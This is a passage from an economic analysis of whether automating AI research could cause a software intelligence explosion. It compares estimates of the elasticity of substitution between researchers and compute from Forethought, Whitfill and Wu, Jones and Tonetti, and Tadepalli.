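The first of Forethought's two answers is that researchers may be able to learn from experiments that use ever smaller fractions of the laboratory's compute. Eth and Davidson point out that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. This is encouraging, but predicting how a known method behaves at a larger scale is easier than finding out which of two new methods will work better at that scale.

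The second answer is that, over the previous decade, algorithms kept improving even though the largest training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI compute, which reduced the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run. This is good evidence against fixed proportions but weaker evidence against a moderately low σ, because the number of researchers rose over the same period. With σ at 0.71 and equal initial shares, ten times the labour would still have raised research effort 2.4-fold with no extra experiments. A single company could also have kept running many near-frontier experiments while the world total fell.

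### A laboratory with an abacus

A commenter on the LessWrong version of Forethought's note objected to the formula itself. CES treats the inputs symmetrically, so it also caps what unlimited compute can do for a fixed number of researchers. If today's AI companies had all their staff but only an abacus to compute with, someone using the formula with ρ = −0.4 and equal weights would calculate that any number of modern chips could speed up research less than sixfold, which is absurd.

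Part of the absurdity comes from the equal weights. In such a world, an extra researcher would be worth almost nothing and a second abacus would be worth a great deal, so a careful modeller would set γ close to one and find a much higher ceiling for compute. A ceiling calculated today also depends on both inputs being valuable now, and researchers' high salaries and laboratories' demand for chips suggest that they are.

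The commenter's historical evidence is harder to dismiss. The commenter estimated that over 13 years the compute available for AI experiments grew by about eight orders of magnitude and the number of people at the frontier by three or four. If the number of people grew by four, compute per person rose ten-thousandfold. If the two inputs also have equal shares today, ρ = −0.4 implies that labour's share 13 years ago was about 2.5%, so doubling the number of researchers at that time would have been nearly useless. The share would have been about 14% at ρ = −0.2 and 39% at ρ = −0.05. A low σ also implies that companies should spend a shrinking part of their budgets on compute as it gets cheaper, which the commenter thought clearly false.

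The evidence counts against a low σ between thinking and compute, but the number of near-frontier experiments has changed far less than the amount of compute. If those experiments are the relevant input, labour's share needn't have been tiny in the past even if σ is low, and companies would have to spend more on compute just to keep running the same number of experiments. The distinction between compute and near-frontier experiments also explains why Whitfill and Wu's two estimates of σ differ.

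### A forecast that returned to σ = 1

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Forethought, August 2025), by Davidson and Houlden, simulates the explosion with fixed compute. It again uses ρ = 0, although Davidson had said in April that this value was probably a bit too high. The paper describes this choice, equivalent to σ = 1, as an important assumption. In the simulation, thinking and experiments each account for half of research effort.

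The simulation starts when a company replaces each of its researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast, which raises cognitive labour 900-fold. Davidson and Houlden assume that this speeds up software progress by a factor between 2 and 32, with a median of 8. They base this factor partly on interviews in which AI researchers said they would progress 40% more slowly with a tenth of the compute.

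Such answers can't identify σ, because different values of σ predict similar slowdowns. With the simulation's median values, including λ = 0.6 for duplicated effort, the slowdown would be 50% at σ = 1, 54% at σ = 0.83 and 57% at σ = 0.7.

Compute limits also lower the estimated returns to research. Davidson and Houlden use a version of r that already includes labour's share, so progress accelerates when r exceeds one. They start from 1.4 for image recognition and raise it to 4 to include new capabilities and improvements made after the main training run. They then lower it to 3 because compute for experiments no longer grows, and to 1.7 because researchers can no longer pick easy improvements at each new scale of hardware. Finally, they lower it to 1.2 to allow for software getting closer to its limits before AI takes over the research.

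The cut from 4 to 3 looks too small given their own equation. If compute had grown as fast as research labour in the past, half of the measured progress would be due to compute, and 4 should fall to 2. The later cuts would then bring the median to about 0.8, below the threshold. They justify the smaller cut partly by arguing that near-frontier experiments matter most and that the number of these experiments hasn't been growing. Sceptics use this argument to support a fixed ceiling, but here it makes the returns to thinking look higher, because extra experiments can't explain past progress if their number didn't grow.

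Forethought's simulations give about a 60% chance that the explosion compresses at least three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20% chance that it compresses at least ten. The chances of compressing the same amounts into four months are 40% and 10%. A year of progress here means a tenfold rise in effective compute, the recent annual rate from chips and algorithms combined. Since Forethought attributes half of this progress to software, three years of progress in one year requires software to advance six times as fast as it has recently.

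The simulations vary the initial jump, the returns to research and the distance to the limits of software, but not σ. In their median case, a 900-fold increase in labour lowers labour's share from one half to about one fifth if σ is 0.83, a value Davidson had considered plausible in April. The chance that progress accelerates after AI takes over the research then falls from 58% to about 18% across the simulations' range of returns. The chance is about 40% if σ is 0.91 and 50% if σ is 0.95.

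A lower σ also shrinks the initial jump in the speed of software progress. With λ = 0.6 applied to all research effort, 900 times the labour makes software progress 7.7 times as fast at σ = 1, enough for three years of AI progress in one year without any further acceleration. At σ = 0.83, the same increase in labour makes software progress only four times as fast.

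## Estimates from AI laboratories, and how the definition of an experiment reverses them

Davidson and Epoch AI argued over an elasticity that economists had measured in factories. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure it in AI laboratories. They got two estimates from the same data: 2.58 when they used total research compute as the experimental input, and about zero when they used the number of near-frontier experiments.

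### Four laboratories over eleven years

The data cover DeepMind from 2014, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023, all through 2024. Whitfill and Wu report 27 observations, one per laboratory per year, although these periods would give only 25.

| Quantity | Source | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Staff (H) | PitchBook, a commercial database of companies | Researchers and other staff appear as one total |
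| Wage (w) | Financial statements for DeepMind to 2023 and OpenAI to 2018; job postings, salary websites and news reports for the rest | Much estimation outside the financial statements |
| Price of compute (u) | Rental rates for the chips each laboratory probably used, per operation | Guesswork about the mix of chips |
| Training compute (K_train) | Epoch AI's list of notable models, added up by year | Repeats the previous year's figure if a laboratory released no major model |
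| Research compute (K) | One third of training compute | One press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024 |

They also assume that AI contributed nothing to research before 2025, so human staff supplied all the cognitive labour.

### From prices to an elasticity

If a laboratory minimises its costs, the CES function ties its compute per employee to the price of labour relative to compute:

ln(K/H) = σ ln(w/u) + constant.

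The elasticity σ is the slope of the line when compute per employee is plotted against the ratio of wages to the price of compute, both in logarithms. Whitfill and Wu give each laboratory its own constant, so lasting differences between laboratories don't affect the slope. They estimate σ at 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. At that value, if the ratio rises tenfold, a laboratory uses about 380 times as much compute per employee.

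But larger models may need larger experiments. If researchers learn mainly from near-frontier experiments, the relevant input is the number of those that a laboratory can run:

E = xK/K_train.

Here x measures how well small experiments predict the results of large ones. If only full-sized experiments are informative, x is 1, and if experiments a thousandth of the size work just as well, x is 1,000. One experiment then costs uK_train/x, so its price depends on the size of the largest training runs as well as on the price of compute. The equation becomes

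ln(K/H) = σ ln(w/u) + (1 − σ) ln K_train + constant.

A constant x doesn't affect the estimate of σ, which is −0.10 in this version, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which thinking and experiments work only in fixed proportions.

Both results come from the growing share of research budgets that laboratories in the data spend on compute. Compute also gets much cheaper, and when an input takes up more of the budget as its price falls, σ must be above one. But training runs grew faster than compute prices fell, so near-frontier experiments became more expensive. For example, if the price of compute halves while the largest training run becomes ten times as big, a near-frontier experiment costs five times as much. Since the budget share rose along with the price of these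 experiments, σ must be below one under this definition.

If the elasticity is 2.58, an explosion requires only that returns to research (r) exceed one. If it is zero, an explosion requires φ > 1, and extra AI researchers add nothing unless the laboratory can also run more near-frontier experiments.

The appendix repeats both estimates with other samples and methods (standard errors in brackets).

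| Sample or method | σ with total research compute | σ with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main result | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
| Adjusted price of compute | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |
| Local wages as an instrument | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

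Something else, such as more productive researchers, may have raised both wages and the use of compute. To address this, the estimate in the last row uses only the part of the relative price that follows general wages for skilled workers in the area.

Whitfill and Wu call the results qualitatively similar throughout, but the 0.89 is below one, and the estimate from 2020 onwards is not reliably above one. The standard errors are probably also too small, because they are clustered by laboratory and there are only four laboratories. Whitfill and Wu also report larger standard errors from simulations, 0.66 and 0.42 for the two main results. With a standard error of 0.42, the near-frontier estimate is just about compatible with the 0.7 that Epoch AI took from manufacturing.

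### What the imputed third does to the estimates

The least reliable figure is research compute, which Whitfill and Wu set at one third of training compute for every laboratory in every year. They warn that the near-frontier estimate "could be badly wrong" because this assumption keeps the number of near-frontier experiments constant. The analysis in the rest of this subsection is original to this report.

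If K is always K_train/3, then ln(K/H) equals ln K_train − ln H, apart from a constant. The first regression therefore measures how fast training compute per employee grew as compute got cheaper. Training runs grew for many reasons besides price, including investors' willingness to pay for them, but all of that growth counts as substitution in the regression.

In the near-frontier regression, ln K_train appears on both sides. Subtracting it from each side and reversing the signs gives

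ln H = −σ ln(w/u) + σ ln K_train + constant.

Research compute has dropped out, leaving an equation for the number of staff. The estimate of −0.10 means that, for a given amount of training compute, laboratories had about as many employees when labour was relatively expensive as when it was cheap. Fixed proportions would produce this result, but so would slow hiring or growth plans that depended on funding rather than wages.

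σ appears twice in this equation, so the data contain a second estimate of it. If the model is right, staff should grow by σ percent for each one percent of extra training compute. The published regression leaves that coefficient free, and the paper doesn't report it. Requiring the two coefficients to agree, as the model does, gives

ln H = σ ln(uK_train/w) + constant.

σ is now the log growth in staff divided by the log growth in the cost of a frontier training run relative to wages. Cunningham and colleagues cite figures showing that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic grew two- to threefold a year between 2022 and 2024, and that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. If compute prices fall by a quarter each year and wages stay flat, the cost of a frontier run rises 3- to 3.75-fold a year, and σ is between about 0.5 and 1.

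This calculation is crude and combines growth rates from different periods, but it shows that the estimate near zero doesn't follow from the near-frontier definition alone. The difference matters because, with equal initial shares, extra thinking can't increase research effort if σ is zero, but can at most double it if σ is 0.5 and raise it at most about 500-fold if σ is 0.9.

It also shows that the most important missing fact is how much the number of near-frontier experiments changed. If it did change, σ depends on how much faster staff grew than experiments. If both grew at the same rate, σ is zero after all.

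Newer data suggest that the assumed ratio of research compute to training compute, one third, is too low. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs and 90% to experiments. That makes research compute nine times training compute, or 27 times the assumed ratio. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) uses documents from the stock-market listings of two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, and finds that final runs took a minority of compute there too. If the assumed ratio were wrong by the same factor every year, correcting it would change only the constant, not σ. Correcting σ would require knowing how the ratio changed between 2014 and 2024, and these figures cover only the end of that period.

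The imputation also weakens an argument against the first regression. Whitfill and Wu reason that if total compute were the right input, controlling for training compute should not change σ, but it changed σ from 2.58 to −0.10. However, the imputation builds training compute into the quantity that the regression explains, so adding training compute as a control would generally change the estimate even if total compute were the right input.

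### Whether laboratories minimise their costs

Whitfill and Wu first posted their analysis online, where commenters raised further problems. One doubted that laboratories choose their inputs the way the method requires. This commenter guessed that Anthropic would progress 1.5 times as fast with twice the researchers, but only 1.18 times as fast with twice the chips. If so, a cost-minimising laboratory would spend about two and a half times as much on researchers as on chips.

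Anthropic instead spends more on research compute than on staff. Epoch AI estimates that it spent $4.1 billion on research and development compute in 2025, out of total expenses of $9.7 billion. Serving customers took another $2.7 billion, so staff and everything else cost at most 0.7 times as much as research compute. Either the guess about productivity is wrong or Anthropic is far from minimising its costs as the model describes them. The latter is quite possible if it can order chips faster than it can find and train good researchers. Whitfill and Wu accepted in their reply that such hiring costs, or bulk discounts on chips, could bias σ if they changed over time.

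They also treat all labour as the same, so their estimates, like the manufacturing data, provide little evidence of how well faster or more capable AI researchers could replace experiments.

### Experiments at a fixed model size

Another commenter raised Davidson's point that better algorithms also reduce the compute that experiments need. Whitfill and Wu agreed that this means σ no longer determines whether an explosion is possible when total compute is the input.

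They noticed that algorithmic progress also changes the estimate. It lets a chip do more useful work each year, so the price of that work falls faster than the price of the chip. Assuming algorithms double in efficiency every eight months, they recalculated σ and got 0.89, the figure in the table's adjusted-price row.

That adjustment looks incomplete. (This correction is also original to this report.) If A is the quality of algorithms, the laboratory buys AK units of useful compute at a price of u/A each, so the equation should be

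ln(AK/H) = σ ln(wA/u) + constant.

The posted equation includes A in the price but not in the quantity. If wages, prices, compute and algorithms all followed steady trends, the estimates of 2.58 and 0.89 together imply that including A in both would give about 1.5. So the one result that seemed to put σ below one with total compute probably does not show that σ is below one.

When near-frontier experiments are the input, A cancels out of the ratio of research to training compute, so better algorithms don't automatically help. Whitfill and Wu suggested that a laboratory could get around this by not training larger models and continuing to experiment on models of today's capability. If algorithms became 100 times as efficient, it could then run 100 times as many of those experiments on the same chips. The commenter agreed that this would work, at least for a while.

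Another participant objected that thinking mostly uses inference while experiments mostly use training, and the two may not become cheaper at the same rate. The participants concluded that if thinking and experiments are complements (σ below one) and each has its own technology, an explosion is possible but requires φ + λ to exceed one for both, unless φ for thinking exceeds one by itself.

Freezing the frontier is useful only if researchers can keep learning how to build better models from experiments on today's. Past progress gives some reason to doubt that they can. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of its estimated efficiency gains to the switch from an older type of network, the LSTM, to the transformer, and to a better balance between model size and training data. Both changes save more compute the larger the training run. In Epoch AI's *How fast can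 algorithms advance capabilities*, a University of Chicago team reports, based on a literature review and small tests, that the largest advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate.

If such advances are typical, a laboratory with a frozen frontier would miss many of the best ideas. Another explanation, from Cunningham and colleagues, is that developers found algorithms suited to large runs because they expected runs to keep growing. Developers with a fixed supply of chips would look for different algorithms. Nobody has yet had to do this at the frontier, so we can't tell from the historical record how well it would work.

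### Trials that could measure the bottleneck

Deliberately varying the inputs would produce better data. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much they discover. If researchers with little compute discover nearly as much as the others, experiments are a weak bottleneck. If they discover far less, a software intelligence explosion on a fixed supply of chips becomes less likely.

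Such a trial can imitate an intelligence explosion without using AIs as researchers. In a CES function with constant returns, the same staff with a hundredth of the compute produces exactly a hundredth of the effort that a hundred times the staff would produce with today's compute. The table shows the results predicted by the formula, assuming equal initial shares.

| σ | Effort left with a tenth of the compute | With a hundredth | Implied gain from 100 times the labour |
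|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 18% | 2.0% | 2.0-fold |
| 0.7 | 24% | 3.7% | 3.7-fold |
| 1 | 32% | 10% | 10-fold |
| 1.5 | 39% | 22% | 22-fold |

Testing a single reduced compute budget is not enough to find σ. A result of 32% with a tenth of the compute fits σ = 1 and equal shares, but it also fits σ = 0.7 if compute accounts for 38% of research effort. With a hundredth of the compute, the first case predicts 10% and the second 6%. A useful trial would therefore need at least two reduced budgets, one of them very small, and enough researchers to average out luck. It would also have to run long enough for researchers to adapt by inventing methods that need less compute.

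Ho and Whitfill also want to test whether algorithms that work in small training runs still work in large ones, which would help decide which of the two definitions of an experiment is right. If results from small runs carry over reliably, a laboratory can learn from many small experiments, and total compute is the better measure. If they often fail at scale, the number of near-frontier experiments matters more. But testing an algorithm at frontier scale requires a frontier training run, which very few organisations can afford.

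A separate set of trials would vary the algorithms and the training data independently to measure how much software progress comes from better data. If most of it does, Ho and Whitfill would consider an explosion less likely. They add that this result would not rule one out, because AI systems might also improve the data by filtering it or building new training environments.

Whitfill and Wu said in 2025 that they planned randomised trials. In a September 2026 paper with Cunningham and colleagues, they called their own estimates "inconclusive" and still listed randomised amounts of labour and compute among the data they hoped laboratories would provide. Such trials are expensive, so the paper suggests using AI labour in place of human teams. Asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both would be cheaper still.

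The survey would provide a good deal of information about today's shares but little about σ. With equal shares, doubling the researchers alone raises research effort by 33% if σ is 0.5, by 41% if it is 1 and by 44% if it is 1.5. Few managers could estimate the effect accurately enough to distinguish these values. Asking about a hundredfold change would separate them better, but managers have no experience of one.

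Several benchmarks from 2026 resemble the proposed trials but don't measure σ. *TasteVal* (2026) compares AI systems with human experts at choosing experiments. An AI system in the researcher's role gets 40 hours on a single H100, a powerful AI chip, and decides which experiments to run, and a separate coding agent carries them out. This design cleanly separates thinking from experiments. Repeating the test with different amounts of chip time and thinking would yield an elasticity, at least for small experiments.

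*MLS-Bench* (2026) let AI agents divide a compute budget among experiments of different sizes. On five tasks in language-model training, the agents generally did worse this way than when they followed a fixed schedule of full-sized runs. Agents that waste experiments are a poor substitute for more experiments, though the next generation may choose better.

*Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.55 between compute used and score across 312 runs, comparing only runs with the same agent and model. The correlation doesn't show that more compute caused the better scores, since an agent whose search is going well may continue for longer. The 95 runs that used less than a quarter of their compute budget still carried out all 40 experiments that counted towards the limit, because those agents chose methods that needed less compute. So even on small tasks, runs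 with the same number of experiments can use very different amounts of compute.

Adding newer years to the original regression would not be straightforward either. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research compute going to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. Inference now supplies part of a laboratory's cognitive labour, so the number of employees no longer measures that labour, and the researchers found no public data on how much laboratories spend on this inference.

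## Models of 2026 in which automation keeps advancing

When σ is below one and people keep a fixed fraction of the tasks, output has a ceiling. Each time AI takes over half of the remaining human tasks, the ceiling rises, and with a task elasticity of 0.5 it quadruples. Growth then depends on how quickly automation advances relative to the bottleneck in the tasks that people still do.

Aghion and colleagues found that automating a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year gives steady growth when σ is below one. Growth can explode only if automation speeds up as technology improves. Several models of 2026 allow this, but they differ on how soon it would matter. In all of them, σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, and none treats experiments as a separate input.

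### Weak links in the economy

Charles Jones and his Stanford colleague Christopher Tonetti expect the bottleneck to hold growth back for decades. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), they call the remaining human tasks weak links, because unlimited output from the other tasks can't make up for limited output from these. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones gives the example of research, where computers invert matrices at enormous speed but people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

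Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3, well below the 0.5 to 0.67 of the earlier calibrated models. They first ask what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at some set of tasks and nothing else changed. GDP would rise by a factor of

(1 − share)^(−σ/(1−σ)),

where the share is the fraction of GDP now paid for those tasks. Software makes up about 2% of American GDP, so infinitely productive software would raise GDP by 2% at σ = 0.5 and by less than 1% at σ = 0.3. For all cognitive work, which they put at a third of GDP, the gain is under a fifth at σ = 0.3, a half at σ = 0.5 and more than threefold at σ = 0.75. These gains are on the low side at every elasticity, because "nothing else changed" means that the people who used to do the cognitive work don't take up any of the remaining tasks.

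For the longer run, Jones and Tonetti look at how automation raised productivity in the past. In their model, a firm hands a task to machines when machines and people cost the same, so the switch saves nothing at first. The gain comes later, as the machines keep improving while people mostly don't. They estimate that in American private business since 1950, machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. In the computer industry, they estimate a gap of at least 9.5 points.

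If automation had stopped in 1950 while machines kept improving at the tasks they already did, at least 87% of the growth in total factor productivity (growth in output that more capital and labour can't explain) would have disappeared by 2023, according to one estimate. Because of the Baumol effect, each further improvement in those machines would have added less to productivity growth.

The weakest part of this history is the count of automated tasks. No statistical office keeps one, so Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in each industry and judge how far each was automated at various dates. They call this measurement "heroic" themselves. By that count, machines did 33% of private-business tasks in 1950 and 81% in 2023. If the true pace of automation was half of what ChatGPT reported, the minimum gap between machines and people falls from 3.6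 points to 0.1. The results also depend on the assumed elasticity. Stopping automation in 1950 would have eliminated at least 57% of productivity growth at σ = 0.1, and more than 100% at σ = 0.5.

### Decades of slow acceleration

To look ahead, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. The economy spends a constant fraction of its output on research, so automating the production of goods also automates research. New ideas improve the machines, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more research. Ideas get harder to find at the rate Davidson used in 2021 (φ = −2).

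In Jones and Tonetti's model, if machines improve as they have in private business, growth in income per person rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. In 2060 people are 13% richer than they would be if growth had stayed at 2%. Whether machines eventually do every task, all but a fraction that shrinks towards zero, or all but a fixed few percent makes little difference for the next 75 years. After that, growth explodes if machines do every task, but falls back towards 0.5% a year, the assumed rate at which people get better at their work, if some tasks permanently remain human.

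If machines throughout the economy improve as they have in the computer industry, growth starts at 4.2% a year, passes 6% by 2030 and nears 10% by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

What separates these two futures is a number that Jones and Tonetti call Φ, which measures how strongly the loop feeds back on itself. It applies to the middle case, in which the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it. Growth explodes if Φ is above one. They show that Φ is approximately

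[h + x/(1 − σ)] / g,

where h is the rate at which people improve at their tasks, x the fraction of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year, and g the growth rate of output. With h at 0.5% and g at 3%, the formula gives the pace of automation that an explosion requires at each elasticity.

| σ | Share of remaining human tasks that machines must take over each year |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5% |
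| 0.30 | 1.75% |
| 0.50 | 1.25% |
| 0.61 | 1.0% |
| 0.83 | 0.4% |

(These thresholds follow from the approximate formula. Jones and Tonetti report only the results for σ = 0.3.)

In the private-business case, x is 1.7%, just below the threshold at σ = 0.3. It would cross the threshold if σ were 0.33. In the computer case, x is 4%, which is above the threshold at every σ, including zero. So a low σ raises the speed that automation must reach to cause an explosion, but doesn't rule one out.

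The private-business case is also less modest than its first fifty years suggest. The exact formula puts Φ at 0.95, and with a population that grows by 1% a year the long-run growth rate is then Φ/(1 − Φ) percent, or 19% a year. At a Φ of 0.97 it would be 32%, above the line that Davidson drew for explosive growth. (The formula and parameter values as printed actually give a Φ of about 1.1. Two values in the calibration table seem to have changed places, and swapping them back gives 0.95.)

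Jones and Tonetti's January 2026 version put this calibration above the threshold and forecast that output in 2060 would be 19% above trend. Their March version put it below the threshold and lowered the 2060 figure to 13%. The revision reversed their conclusion about whether growth ever explodes but barely changed their forecast for the next few decades. Their forecast of a slow start is therefore much more robust than their long-run findings.

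Jones and Tonetti's model still depends on history being a good guide to the pace of automation. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post written after a talk by Jones, cites 13% growth by 2040 as the paper's fastest scenario, somewhat faster than in the March version. The blogger expects at least 30% by then and thinks automation will come earlier than Jones is willing to imagine. The pace of automation seems to be the right thing to argue about, because Jones and Tonetti's two cases have the same σ but differ by more than a factor of two in how fast machines take over tasks.

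### Low thresholds at an elasticity of one

At σ = 1, much less automation can be enough, even if it advances no further. The 13% threshold that World Commerce Review reported comes from a working paper by Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek, *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026). They treat AI as one sector in a network of sectors whose discoveries help one another.

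A stripped-down version with two sectors explains how a threshold can be so low. Let better software and better chips both increase the supply of AI labour, and let AI do a fraction f of the research tasks in both sectors. At σ = 1, each 1% of extra AI labour adds f percent to research effort, however much AI labour there already is. That raises software quality by f times the returns to software research, and chip quality by f times the returns to chip research. Both gains feed back into AI labour, so growth accelerates if

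f × (r_software + r_chips) > 1.

If software research had returns of 1 and chip research had none, AI would have to do all the research to reach the threshold. If chip research also had returns of 5, AI would only have to do a sixth of the tasks. These returns are illustrative. Each sector added to the loop lowers the threshold further, as does reinvesting growing economic output in more chips.

None of this applies when the elasticity is below one. If AI does 13% of research tasks and never learns another, unlimited AI labour raises research effort by at most 43% at σ = 0.61 and 22% at σ = 0.3. With complements, no fixed level of automation below 100% can be a threshold for endless acceleration. The condition has to be about how fast automation advances, and Tadepalli reports that Davidson and his co-authors also use a task model to study how much this speed matters.

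Such a condition follows from the result of Aghion and colleagues for steady automation, in which technology grows at the rate rq/(1 − σ) when a fraction q of the remaining human research tasks becomes automated each year. Now suppose that each 1% improvement in technology removes τ percent (tau) of the human share of tasks. Then q is τ times the growth rate of technology. Today's growth produces future growth rτ/(1 − σ) times as fast, and it accelerates if

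rτ > 1 − σ.

The speed of automation needed for an explosion is half as high when σ is 0.5 as it is under fixed proportions. The required speed is finite at every value of σ.

### A ceiling that rises with capability

Tadepalli builds this race into a model of an AI laboratory with a fixed staff and a fixed stock of chips. He wants to replace the usual assumption that enough weak researchers equal one strong researcher, which implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds that implausible. He therefore separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of work it does per chip on those tasks. If AI gets better at a task it can already do, that counts as efficiency.

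Let L be the number of human researchers and X the AI labour, measured in the number of researchers it could replace on the automated tasks. With m for the automated share (Tadepalli writes α), research effort R follows the task formula of Aghion and colleagues, with AI labour in place of capital. Its ceiling is therefore

L(1 − m)^(−1/(1−σ)).

The table shows this ceiling when AI does 90% of the tasks, and the effort a laboratory reaches with limited AI labour. All figures are multiples of what the human staff would achieve alone.

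| σ | Ceiling at 90% automation | Effort if AI labour is 100 times human labour | Effort if it is 10,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.61 | about 370 | 68 | 315 |
| 0.83 | about 760,000 | 82 | 2,900 |

(The figures follow from Tadepalli's formula. The 760,000 corresponds to the million given earlier for *GATE*'s highest elasticity, and the gap comes entirely from rounding σ from 0.833 to 0.83.)

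In a laboratory with a hundred AI researchers for every human, it would make little difference whether the elasticity was 0.61 or 0.83, although the ceiling is two thousand times as high at 0.83. An elasticity of zero, however, would give a noticeably different result from 0.61.

Effort also can't exceed L + X, the total labour available. Once the automated share passes X/(L + X), further automation adds nothing, because the laboratory doesn't have enough AI labour for all the tasks AI could do, and people return to some of them. With ten times as much AI labour as human labour, the threshold is 91%.

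The feedback loop is complete only if both limits depend on technology. Tadepalli's technology level has no natural unit, so we can measure it by efficiency and call it A, as in the earlier models.

1. AI labour X grows in proportion to A, since the number of chips is fixed.
2. The human share of tasks, 1 − m, shrinks in proportion to A^(−τ).
3. The ceiling therefore rises in proportion to A^(τ/(1−σ)), while the total supply of labour eventually rises in proportion to A.
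4. Research effort follows whichever of the two rises more slowly.

Putting that effort into the idea production function gives dA/dt proportional to A^p, with

p = φ + λ × (the smaller of 1 and τ/(1 − σ)).

An explosion requires p to exceed one, which splits into two conditions (for φ below one):

- efficiency: r > 1
- capability: rτ/(1 − σ) > 1

In Whitfill and Wu's condition for an elasticity below one, the exponent was φ alone, because their ceiling depended on a fixed supply of experiments. Tadepalli's ceiling depends on the tasks that people still do, and better AI keeps raising that ceiling. Tadepalli's first condition is the same as Whitfill and Wu's condition for an elasticity above one.

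If efficiency improves fast enough but capability does not, the remaining human tasks hold research back through the Baumol effect. If capability improves fast enough but efficiency does not, the laboratory spreads a nearly fixed amount of AI labour over more and more tasks.

In this model, growth can explode even though the automated share of research approaches 100% without ever reaching it. Aghion and colleagues, by contrast, obtained a singularity for σ below one by automating everything. The model does not need full automation because it assumes that τ stays constant forever, so that the last thousandth of the human tasks is as easy to automate as the first tenth. If automation stopped permanently at 95%, research effort could never exceed 20 times the human level at σ = 0, or about 2,200 times at σ = 0.61, and the growth rate would eventually fall. A 2,200-fold increase would still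 transform AI research, but it would not meet Tadepalli's definition of an explosion.

### From task lengths to an automated share

No published list of AI research tasks shows which ones AI can do. Tadepalli notes that Anthropic has sorted its own research work into 378 categories and rated how far each is automated, but the company has released only totals. He instead infers the speed of automation from time horizons. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, defines a model's time horizon as the time a skilled human needs for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. Since 2023 the longest horizon has doubled about every 131 days.

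Tadepalli converts horizons into shares of work automated by assuming that AI can do every research task shorter than its horizon and none that is longer. He uses the human completion times in METR's test suite to estimate how working hours divide between short and long tasks, and from this estimates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that people still do. Because the chips in his model are fixed, he counts only the 46% of horizon growth that he attributes to better software. On these figures, software progress alone shrinks the human share of the work by about 69% a year.

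Tadepalli's pace of automation is almost 70 times that in Jones and Tonetti's private-business case, measured as a continuous rate. The difference between their elasticities matters much less, since raising σ from 0.3 to 0.61 multiplies the effect of a given pace of automation by 1.8. The two paces aren't fully comparable, because Jones and Tonetti count physical work across the economy, while Tadepalli counts research tasks on a computer. Inputs have also grown much faster in AI research than in the economy, which raises the pace of automation required. Still, their conclusions differ so much mostly because of the pace of automation, and only slightly because of σ.

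Tadepalli divides the growth rates of the ceiling on research effort and of efficiency by the growth rate of research labour. Staff at frontier laboratories has grown by about 0.86 log points a year (roughly 2.4-fold), which gives ratios of 3.45 for the ceiling and 1.07 for efficiency. Both ratios need to exceed one, and at the baseline capability meets this condition comfortably while efficiency barely does.

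Capability passes even with fixed proportions (σ = 0). The figure is about 1.35 at his other baseline values, because the human share of tasks has shrunk faster than research labour has grown. Even the worst case for substitution between tasks therefore doesn't prevent an explosion if automation is this fast.

Automation may be slower than this. The estimate of how work divides between short and long tasks comes from the 15 tasks in the suite that took people more than four hours, and the longest took 18.5 hours. If Tadepalli includes all tasks over one hour, each doubling of the horizon automates only about 30% of the remaining work. The capability figure then falls to about 1.4 at σ = 0.61 and to 0.54 at σ = 0. With this slower automation, σ matters again, because the condition fails for any elasticity below about 0.46.

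The sharp cut-off by task length is also generous to AI. METR's tasks have automatic scoring and a clear scope, and they require little outside context. Choosing which hypothesis to test, Jones's example of a weak link, may take a good researcher only ten minutes, but a longer time horizon doesn't obviously make AI better at it.

### Why σ explains so little of the outcome

Tadepalli runs 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from ranges that cover the published evidence. He says no estimate of σ exists, so he uses *GATE*'s 0.61 as the baseline and draws values evenly between zero and 0.83. An explosion occurs in 49% of the simulations. He warns against reading this as a probability, since the ranges reflect disagreement in the literature and the data come from past AI development.

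The rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45% of the variance in whether an explosion occurs, and σ accounts for 2%. Efficiency matters more because the baseline result is close to one and estimates of efficiency progress differ by more than a factor of ten. The highest of his four estimates, from falling prices for running open models, is 1.17 log points a year. The lowest, which counts only improvements that help small and large training runs equally, is 0.09. Explosions occur in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

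σ appears only in the capability condition, which usually holds anyway. Still, 2% of the variance is a smaller-sounding number than its practical meaning. The next table fixes σ and lets the other inputs vary over Tadepalli's ranges.

| σ | Draws in which capability improves fast enough | Draws with an explosion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57% | 34% |
| 0.30 | 81% | 47% |
| 0.61 | 99% | 56% |
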